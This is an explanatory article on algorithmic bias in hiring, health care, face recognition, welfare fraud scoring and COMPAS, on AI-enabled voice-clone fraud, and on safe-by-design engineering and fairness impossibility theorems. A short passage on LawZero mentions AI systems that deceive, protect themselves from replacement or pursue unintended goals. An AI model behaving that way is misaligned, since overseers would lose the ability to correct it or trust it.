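# Algorithmic bias and deliberate misuse of AI, and what safe-by-design methods can do about them

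## What do algorithmic bias, deliberate misuse and safe by design mean?

Algorithmic bias and deliberate misuse are two ways artificial intelligence (AI) systems harm people. Algorithmic bias is systematic error or unequal treatment by an AI system that disadvantages some groups, usually without anyone intending it. Deliberate misuse occurs when a person or group uses an AI system to cause harm or commit a crime. Both differ from loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot reliably stop or correct them. Engineers call a product "safe by design" when it is built so that a hazard is absent or sharply limited from the start, and some AI researchers want to build AI systems that way.

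### A hiring tool and a cloned voice

Between December 2018 and December 2022, pymetrics screened job applicants for 156 employers with online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, it trained a model (a program that picks up patterns from examples) to distinguish between the gameplay of at least 50 people already in the role and that of random people in its database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the employer saw "do not recommend" for anyone who scored under 0.5. A human was unlikely to look at those applications again, since a position drew about 2,400 applications on average.

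*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applies the test that US regulators use to the records of 4.2 million job applications. A job fails the test when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most-selected group's rate and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. When all the jobs were pooled, the hiring tool pymetrics passed, recommending 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines look at each job separately, and 10.6% of the positions with enough data failed for Black applicants. In Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers explain that a tool can look fair on average if it often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work and rarely for finance. They calculate that 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would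 have gone forward at the most-favoured group's rate.

Pymetrics does not seem to have intended this. Its games contain no overt information about race, and the company tried to remove bias from each model it produced.

Nobody can tell from these records whether the rejected applicants were as well qualified as the rest. Ruling out that difference requires an experiment. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) wrote candidate profiles with fixed qualifications, varied only the stated gender, race and disability, and gave them to 29 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The chatbot-style models among them picked women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. In another experiment, which its researchers describe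 in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, leading models assessed about 361,000 fictitious résumés and also favoured women, but put Black men at a disadvantage. All these cases are bias because a person's group systematically changes the outcome, whichever group is disadvantaged.

Misuse looks quite different. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes how Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number one morning in May. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. Her daughter had been at work the entire time. Cloning software can copy a voice convincingly from as little as three seconds of speech, and people post far more than that on social media.

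Companies are targets too. In November 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against three people who, they allege, stole about $129 million by using AI to imitate chief executives on phone and video calls, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). They also allege that the scheme relied only partly on AI, since one of the accused played the lawyer himself from a handwritten script.

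The voice cloner in such a fraud does what its makers built it to do, and the harm comes from the purpose of the person using it. Making it more accurate would therefore help the fraudster along with everyone else, whereas making a hiring model more accurate for every group reduces the harm it does. Bias and misuse can also overlap, since an employer could knowingly choose a biased screening tool to keep a group out.

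### Where the grouping comes from

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, launched the Montreal nonprofit LawZero on 3 June 2025. In *Introducing LawZero*, he wrote that its research would help reduce the likelihood of known dangers, "including algorithmic bias, intentional misuse, and loss of human control". LawZero (2025) listed the same dangers in its press release and linked them to "today's systems".

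Bias and misuse get little more than that mention. Both texts are mostly about AI systems that deceive, protect themselves from replacement or pursue goals their makers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. LawZero's answer is Scientist AI, a design for an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Bengio hints at an approach to bias and misuse but doesn't work out a mechanism. He suggests that an AI that studies people need not imitate their prejudices or serve their worst aims, much as a psychologist can study a sociopath without acting like one.

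The emphasis has since narrowed further. LawZero's home page now describes its work as solving misalignment and mentions neither bias nor misuse. LawZero also has far more money, since Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million in September 2026, as LawZero (2026) announced.

The dangers on the list also once seemed to differ in timing. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio called bias and fake content short-term and already well established, and placed loss of control and AI help for terrorists further in the future. That ordering has become dated, as LawZero's home page now describes frontier systems acting "in dangerously misaligned ways" and causing serious incidents in the real world.

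### How developers make a model

Developers build most of today's general-purpose AI systems in the same sequence of stages, and each protective design acts at one or more of those stages.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer collects an enormous amount of text and has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of it. After each round of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the right answer a little more likely. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it behaves erratically and follows instructions badly. It already has most of its abilities, and the later stages mainly draw them out and refine them, as Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. A developer who wants a model never to learn something therefore has to filter the data before pretraining starts.

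Developers next fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. They then usually add learning from human ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback). People judge the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. An algorithm then adjusts the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In one variant, another AI judges the answers using a set of written rules. If the human or AI raters fail to recognise a bad answer, or the reward model predicts their judgements wrongly, the main model learns the mistake.

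In these middle stages, developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid prejudiced language. This training can have side effects. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after it, and found that the advantage for women and for Black candidates grew to about five times its original size, while the penalty for disabled candidates grew to about two and a half times. But qualifications, which had almost no effect on the raw models' assessments, mattered far more after the training, so a developer could hardly skip it and still have a usable hiring tool.

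The last stage is deployment. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add filters that check each request and answer and block any that look dangerous. These filters are often classifiers, which are smaller models that sort inputs into categories. If the company instead releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them without filters, so any remaining protection has to be inside the model.

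A narrow tool like pymetrics's skips most of the usual training sequence because the company trains it directly on examples for one job. Scientist AI would also depart from that sequence, because LawZero's long-term plan is for developers to train it from scratch for a different objective.

### Remove, guard, warn

Safety by design has its roots in chemical engineering. Designers usually found the hazards in a plant and then added protective equipment to control them. Trevor Kletz, an engineer who had worked on safety by design since the 1970s, argued in *Inherently Safer Plants* for instead changing the design so that there was less hazard to control.

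Kletz's starting point was the explosion at Flixborough in England in 1974. The plant held a large stock of hot, flammable liquid under pressure, because each pass converted only a little of the raw material and most of it had to go round again. Ten years later, a toxic chemical leaked at Bhopal in India. It was an intermediate product that was convenient, but not essential, to store. Kletz summed up the lesson as "what you don't have, can't leak". An engineer can apply it by using less of a dangerous substance, replacing it with a safer one, keeping it in a milder form, or dropping a hazardous operation.

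He defined inherent safety strictly. A water spray against fire did not qualify, because someone or something has to turn it on and the valves may stick. Fire-resistant insulation needs no switching on, but he did not count it either, because it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. The inherently safer choice is a material that does not burn.

Machine-safety standards turn this preference into a fixed order. Under the international standard ISO 12100, designers start with inherently safe design, then add safeguards, and only then rely on information for the user (Keyence, *3-step Method*). An earlier edition (ISO, 2003) explained that protection built into the machine is likely to keep working, whereas "even well-designed safeguarding may fail or be violated" and users may not follow instructions. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, reproduced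 on the product-safety website Certifico, uses the same ranking and requires manufacturers to apply its principles "in the order given", starting with eliminating hazards.

Voice cloning shows what each level could mean for AI:

- **Remove.** A company sells synthetic speech in a fixed set of voices, all belonging to actors who agreed to it, and leaves the cloning function out.
- **Guard.** The company offers cloning, but the software first makes the speaker read out a random sentence live, to confirm consent.
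- **Warn.** The company asks the customer to tick a box stating that they have the right to copy the voice.

In March 2025 Consumer Reports assessed six popular voice-cloning products. Arshad reports that four only required users to tick a box confirming they had the right to clone the voice. The makers of the other two had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder.

The engineers' reasons for this order apply even more strongly to misuse of AI. Machinery rules cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but that mostly means predictable carelessness, such as a worker reaching past a guard to save time. A fraudster deliberately looks for gaps in the safeguards, and a tick box does not stop someone who is willing to lie.

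Bias fits the scheme less well, because an engineer cannot take it out like a hazardous substance from a plant. The makers of the pymetrics games had, in a sense, removed race from the inputs, but racial differences still appeared in the recommendations. Removing the hazard would mean removing whatever connects how people play to the group they belong to, and that may be hard to separate from the signal the employer is paying for. Misuse raises a similar problem. Much knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, and a model that has never learned how a poison works is also less help to a doctor treating a poisoned patient.

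Kletz called his proposals "aims, not panaceas", and warned that a safer design can bring new hazards. Engineers therefore combine the levels, and so do AI companies. Dung and Mai calculate how much this can help. Suppose ten safeguards each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, the chance is still one in ten, and the other nine safeguards add no protection. The second case applies to a set of filters that the same trick can defeat, which is a good reason to include at least one protection of a different kind.

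### A loose and a strict use of the phrase

"Safe by design" can mean two different things when applied to AI. In the loose sense, it covers any protection that a company plans early instead of adding after a scandal. Child-safety groups and regulators use "Safety by Design" this way, for principles that ask companies to think about abuse from the start of development. A filter or a reporting button can count in this sense, but by Kletz's standards both are protective equipment, no matter how early a company plans them.

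In the strict sense of "safe by design", the design must come with an argument for why the hazard is absent or limited. Dung and Mai reserve the term for approaches that aim for systems "with principled safety guarantees". Such guarantees are hard to get for ordinary neural networks, the large webs of adjustable numbers that make up current models, because nobody knows how to prove much about what they will do. Most such approaches therefore either avoid neural networks or train them very differently from usual. Dung and Mai examine the example of Scientist AI, whose safety argument rests on building an AI that answers questions and pursues no goals.

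A single project can include both safe-by-design methods and external safeguards. Bengio also proposes using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates whether another system's action would cause harm and blocks it if so. However well founded the guardrail is, it does not make the dangerous system itself safe by design.

Dung and Mai note that even a guarantee in the strict sense, a mathematical proof, covers only the definition of safety someone wrote down, which may be too narrow to exclude a catastrophe. A provably safe system might also perform so much worse than its rivals that nobody uses it.

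## How does an AI system become biased?

Bias can enter an AI system at any stage of development, and a fix that works for one cause may not work for another. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles too often, so she adds photographs of women until the sexes are balanced, and the detector improves. The other uses human assessors' ratings to train a program that predicts which job candidates are suitable, and it rarely picks women. He also collects more data on women, but this doesn't help because the new ratings contain the same prejudice as the old ones.

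The practice of classifying bias by its origin goes back to Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which describes three kinds. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the people who commission and build a system. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools. For example, an airline booking screen can show only a few flights at once, so the ranking method largely determines which flights travel agents sell. Emergent bias appears only in use, for instance when the users differ from those the designers expected.

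Suresh and Guttag divide the subject more finely, into six sources of harm listed in the order that developers build a system. Their later version adds a seventh, learning bias, which *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) describes as modelling choices that widen gaps in performance. Several of these sources can affect the same system at once.

### An unjust history, accurately recorded

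Even accurate data can lead to a harmful system, a problem Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched the facts but reinforced a stereotype, and Google chose to show more women. More data cannot settle which result is right, because the question is about values.

Deleting race or sex from the data does not remove the prejudice in past decisions. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply to a lender for loans, all equally able to repay. Of the white applicants, 900 live in the north postcode and 100 in the south, and the numbers are reversed for Black applicants. In the past, loan officers approved 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The approval rate in the records is therefore 76% in the north and 44% in the south.

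The lender now deletes race from its data and trains a model to predict whether an officer would have approved each loan. Only postcode still distinguishes the applicants, so everyone in the north scores 76% and everyone in the south scores 44%. If the lender approves every score above 50%, 90% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants get a loan. The gap has grown from 40 percentage points to 80, even though the data no longer includes race.

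Deleting the postcode as well would solve the problem in this simple example, but real datasets contain many such stand-ins, including schools, first names and shopping habits. A model can combine several weak ones to predict race fairly well. Deleting race from the data also makes bias harder to find, because an auditor needs to know people's race to compare the results.

### People missing from the data

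A model learns little about people who rarely appear in its training data. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, took about 45% of its images from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a test in which a model trained on it was worse at recognising things such as a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India than in those from North America and Western Europe. Such gaps in the data often result from how developers collect it. For instance, a dataset gathered through a smartphone app will include too few older and poorer people.

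A model trained on a sample that exactly mirrors the population can still perform badly for a minority. Training usually reduces the average error over all the examples, and a group that makes up 5% of them contributes little to that average. If a model makes errors on 2% of the majority and 30% of this minority, its overall error rate is only 3.4%, which may well satisfy the developer.

### The wrong target

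Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they train the model on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place. For example, an analyst who wants data on crimes may use police data on arrests. Random errors in a proxy matter little because they average out with enough data, but errors that differ between groups remain. If police patrol one area more heavily, the same amount of crime there leads to more arrests. This problem is part of the dispute over COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending.

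An unusually well-documented case comes from US health care, where many health systems run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients with the greatest needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one of the most widely used, at a large academic hospital. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, along with its inputs, its target and the patients' medical records, which is access that outside researchers rarely get. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

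At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and did so about equally well for both groups. But Black patients generated an average of $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so using costs to measure illness understated how sick they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors.

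To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure is an ideal because the simulation used the patients' actual health, which a hospital cannot know in advance.

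The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's own data, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted the costs of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The model that predicted chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the model that predicted total costs.

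The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the method unchanged, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Even the better target, a count of recorded conditions, is a proxy for illness. Suresh and Guttag point out that having a diagnosis is different from having the disease, and that some groups are more likely to go undiagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count may still understate how ill they are.

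### One model for unlike groups

The same measurement can mean different things for different people. Doctors use HbA1c, a blood test, to diagnose and monitor diabetes, but studies suggest that HbA1c levels vary with ethnicity and sex in complicated ways. Complications of the disease also differ between ethnic groups. A single model that treats an HbA1c value the same way for everyone may therefore not work well for any group, even if each is equally represented in the data. Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias.

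Deleting race or sex from the data can't help here, and may remove information the model needs. The problem also complicates research on bias. Obermeyer and colleagues used HbA1c as one sign that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The test itself may account for part of that difference, although blood pressure and kidney function also indicated that Black patients were sicker.

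### Tests that miss the failure

Testing can miss these problems because the test data often have the same gaps as the training data. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two collections of face photographs that researchers used as benchmarks. Darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of the people in one and 4.4% in the other. A product could fail on most darker-skinned women and still score well overall.

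Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each face by sex and rated its skin type on a six-point scale that dermatologists use. Then they ran three commercial products that guess whether a face is male or female on the portraits.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
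|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

*Error rates in Gender Shades, tested in April and May 2017.*

For women with the darkest skin type, MIT News reports error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% in two of the systems, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *Gender Shades* also found the most errors among darker-skinned women in the South African parliament, where the pictures were good and members had every skin type, so the generally lower quality of the African portraits does not seem to explain the gap. The likely cause is that the training data contained too few faces of darker-skinned women, but this is an inference because the companies did not disclose that data.

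Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. The US standards institute NIST has tested many recognition algorithms. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that when an algorithm fails to match two pictures of the same person, the cause is often bad photography, such as poor lighting of dark skin. False matches between different people occur even with excellent pictures, and are more common for groups with too few faces in the training data. The size of the problem varies a great deal between algorithms. NIST (2019) found that some did not produce high rates of false matches for particular groups when searching a database, and that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

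In 2025, police in the UK were still using facial recognition software that could produce far more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software, which officers use to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with custody photographs. The laboratory searched a database of about 180,000 images for people who were not in it, so any match was false. When it set the required similarity at 0.8, the software produced a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

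At a stricter setting of 0.9, the false matches disappeared, but the software found the right person in only 91.9% of the searches where that person was in the database, compared with more than 99.9% with no minimum similarity. The rate was 98% for Asian, 91% for white and 87% for Black people. Choosing a setting therefore means choosing between kinds of error, and some of that choice was deliberate. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

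Better software exists. Biometric Update reports that the police had an outdated version, and that its maker says later versions are much less biased. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) announced that the government had bought a replacement from another supplier. According to the Home Office, tests found settings at which the replacement is highly accurate, with no significant difference between groups. London's live face recognition, which scans passers-by, also made few mistakes at a strict setting. The UK Parliament's research office, POST, counts 2,067 correct alerts out of 2,077 in 2024–25. Ten errors are too few to show much about differences between groups.

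### Scores in officials' hands

A system that passes its tests can still do harm if people use it for a purpose it wasn't designed for. For example, US courts have used scores that predict future crime to help decide how long a sentence should be, though the scores weren't meant for that. Suresh and Guttag call this deployment bias, and it overlaps with what Friedman and Nissenbaum called emergent bias.

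The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal shows how much damage officials can do when they act on a risk score. The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare and could reclaim it if their application was wrong. From 2013 it used a learning algorithm to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials checked the high-scoring ones by hand. The algorithm took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials received no explanation of why an application had a high score.

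The Dutch tax authority often treated errors as fraud. It stopped payments to families and demanded back the whole allowance over small mistakes such as a missing signature. The affair affected tens of thousands of parents, many of whom owed tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over it in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

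The algorithm caused only part of the harm. Officials also pursued families by investigating whole childcare agencies. A high score brought a family under scrutiny, but the repayments were ruinous because of how the authority applied the law. Unlike the made-up lender, the tax authority had put a sensitive characteristic directly into the model, so deleting it would have removed at least one explicit source of discrimination.

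### Reviewers who trust too much

Organisations often respond to concerns about bias by having a person check the result. Poama and Fosch-Villaronga (2025), in *AI bias*, warn that the checker may have automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking carefully for evidence. They cite an experiment at Georgia Tech in which people followed a robot's directions during a simulated fire, even after it had led them the wrong way.

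The doctors in the US health-care study corrected little of the score's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. If it had chosen the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%. It is unclear from these figures whether the doctors trusted the score too much or had other reasons for their choices, such as eligibility rules.

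Human checks are also the main protection in British police searches. The Home Office requires a trained operator and an investigating officer to examine every potential match, and to look for other evidence before acting. Police inspectors have since found that this does not always happen. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that officers had relied too heavily on a match in a small number of cases.

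The consequences can be serious. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. One was of Porcha Woodruff, who was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking while eight months pregnant, even though surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

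Telling reviewers to be more suspicious also has a drawback. Poama and Fosch-Villaronga note that people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake tend to avoid it afterwards, even if it is more accurate than they are.

### Decisions that become data

Once a system is in use, its decisions affect what its owners record, and those records may train the next version. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past patrols recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. If the police divide their patrols in the same proportion, they will tend to find offences in that proportion, and the new figures will seem to confirm the old ones. If they send every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, patrols will record nothing in the other, and the gap between the two records will grow without limit. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) analyses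 such processes mathematically. Reports from victims can weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the patrols are.

Feedback loops also form when a decision prevents anyone from finding out whether it was wrong. The made-up lender will find out if a borrower in the north defaults, but never whether the people it rejected in the south would have repaid. An employer has the same problem if it trains a hiring tool on its current staff, uses the tool to choose new staff, and later retrains it on them. The new training data won't include the applicants the tool wrongly rejected, who could have been examples of good employees.

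## Can a system be fair by every measure at once?

People can agree on all the figures about an algorithm and still disagree about whether it is biased. Both sides of the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that many US courts consult on bail, sentencing and parole, drew their evidence from the same records but used different measures of fairness. Researchers soon proved that a system can rarely satisfy all of these measures at once.

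### One set of records, two verdicts

COMPAS uses a questionnaire to rate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, on a scale from 1 to 10. Race is not an input. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, and checked which of the pretrial defendants had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". Among defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%) had such a score. Among those who did have a new arrest, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have a low score (48% compared with 28%).

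Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, analysed the same data and "unequivocally" rejected the charge of racial bias, according to *Response to ProPublica*, a statement on the website of its successor, equivant. Northpointe argued that the higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants given that label were arrested again. ProPublica replied that this may satisfy the judges who use the score, but that the score looks very different to the defendants it misclassifies.

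Critics also objected to ProPublica's cutoff and its data, but neither objection removes the gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that a large gap remains if only scores of 8 or more count as high risk, and among defendants with few previous offences. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in building the dataset inflated the overall share of people with a new arrest from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the figures for how reliable the label was, but has little effect on the error rates ProPublica criticised.

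### Four measures of fairness

Most measures of fairness start from four counts within each group. True positives (TP) are people the tool flags who reoffend, and false positives (FP) are people it flags who don't. False negatives (FN) are people it doesn't flag who reoffend, and true negatives (TN) are people it doesn't flag who don't.

| Rate | Formula | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
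| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate, or false negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | 28% | 48% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 63% | 59% |

*COMPAS in Broward County, calculated from ProPublica's counts.*

**Equal selection rates** mean the tool flags the same share of each group. The four-fifths test for hiring tools is a loose version of this measure. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit employment and university admissions but are hard to justify for predicting crime.

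A system has **equal error rates** if its false positive rate and its miss rate are each the same across groups. People who won't reoffend are then equally likely to be wrongly flagged whichever group they belong to, and people who will reoffend are equally likely to be missed.

**Equal precision** means that a flag is equally likely to be right in each group.

**Calibration** applies to the scores themselves, before anyone sets a cutoff. If S is the score, Y = 1 means that the person reoffends, and G is their group, a calibrated score satisfies

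P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

for every score s and every group g. In words, of the people in any group who get a score of 70%, 70% reoffend. COMPAS scores aren't probabilities, so researchers check a weaker version, that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Chouldechova found this to be approximately true. A calibrated score can still have unequal precision, for example if most flagged people in one group are just above the cutoff and most in the other are far above it.

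### Why equal precision leads to unequal errors

Chouldechova showed that the error rates and the precision are tied together by the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number of reoffenders is pN, and the tool catches a share 1 − FNR of them. Precision determines how many false flags come with each correct one, namely (1 − PPV)/PPV. For instance, a precision of 70% means three false flags for every seven correct ones. Multiplying these together gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

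FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor rises with the base rate, so the group with a higher share of reoffenders must have a higher false positive rate.

Suppose a tool has a precision of 70% and a miss rate of 30% in two groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
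| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Of these, missed | 15 | 9 |
| Of these, flagged | 35 | 21 |
| Don't reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| Of these, flagged | 15 | 9 |
| False positive rate | 15/50 = 30% | 9/70 ≈ 13% |

The tool is more than twice as likely to flag a harmless person in group A as one in group B, even though it is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

In ProPublica's data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these rates differed and COMPAS was nearly equally precise for both groups, its error rates were bound to differ, but not by quite as much as they did. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, the formula would give Black defendants a false positive rate 1.6 times that of white defendants, but the actual figure was 1.9 times.

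Changing this result means giving up something else. One option is to lower group A's false positive rate to 13% and keep the precision at 70%, but the tool would then miss 70% of group A's reoffenders. Chouldechova's calculation for Black defendants in Broward County also gives a miss rate of around 70%. Another option is to set both error rates to 30% in both groups and let the precision vary. In group B, the tool would then flag 21 people rightly and 21 wrongly, so a flag would be right half the time, compared with 70% in group A. Chouldechova thinks unequal precision may be the best choice in some cases, and notes that courts could achieve it by using different cutoffs for different groups.

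### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who reoffend, and the same average score in both groups for people who don't. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

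The proof needs little more than school algebra. Let x be the average score of people who don't reoffend and y the average score of people who do. If the score is calibrated, its average over the whole group must equal the base rate p, so

(1 − p)x + py = p

Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 30%, this gives two equations:

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3

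The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction, with every reoffender scoring 1 and everyone else scoring 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and other solutions exist. The simplest is to give everyone the base rate as their score, which meets all three conditions but does not help a judge distinguish one defendant from another.

The theorem makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so replacing the software with a human judge doesn't avoid the problem.

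Smola and Smola (2026) show in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ between groups, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three fairness measures: equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration. A coin toss satisfies the first two, since it flags half of each group and half of the harmless people in each group, but it predicts nothing. A tool can therefore pass a fairness test because it is useless. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) complains that companies selling hiring tools advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let independent auditors test whether the tools predict job performance.

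Smola and Smola also prove that no finite list of measures can certify a system as fair. If the two groups' data differ at all, the system will always fail some measure that isn't on the list. But their definition of a measure is so broad that it covers many differences nobody would consider unjust.

More accurate predictions do reduce the conflict. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) study scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They show that for yes-or-no outcomes, a weighted sum of the miscalibration and the imbalance between groups equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a number that depends only on the groups. That number is the difference between a group's share of the people who reoffend and its share of those who don't. In the example above, group A makes up 62.5% of the reoffenders and 41.7% of the rest, a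 difference of about 21 percentage points. Halving the squared error therefore halves the total unfairness, while a fix that leaves accuracy unchanged only moves unfairness from one measure to another. When Elzayn and Goldin tried existing fairness methods on the COMPAS data, reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and raise the total. The total can be misleading, though, because unfairness in opposite directions cancels out.

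### Choosing by the cost of a mistake

One response to the theorems is to choose a measure by the harm each kind of error does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* compares two uses of the same risk score. If a high score keeps people in jail, a false positive takes away a harmless person's freedom, and a higher false positive rate for Black defendants seems unfair to them. If a high score gets people helpful services, a false positive is a benefit, and the same gap no longer seems unfair to them. It is then more important to compare how many people in each group miss out on help they need.

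Some philosophers think the choice does not depend on the use. Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only standard statistical measure that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be different evidence about people from different groups. Lily Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups at once. A score may be calibrated for Black and white people but not for young and old people, so it still doesn't mean the same thing for everyone. The dispute stems from a disagreement about whether fairness concerns the information a score gives the judge or what happens to the defendant as a result.

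### Close enough

The theorems rule out exact equality, but few people need it. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the use. Through mathematical analysis and experiments on five real datasets, they found that small tolerances allow many models with roughly equal false positive rates, miss rates and precision, even when base rates differ moderately. Having only a few loans, job interviews or similar opportunities to offer can also help.

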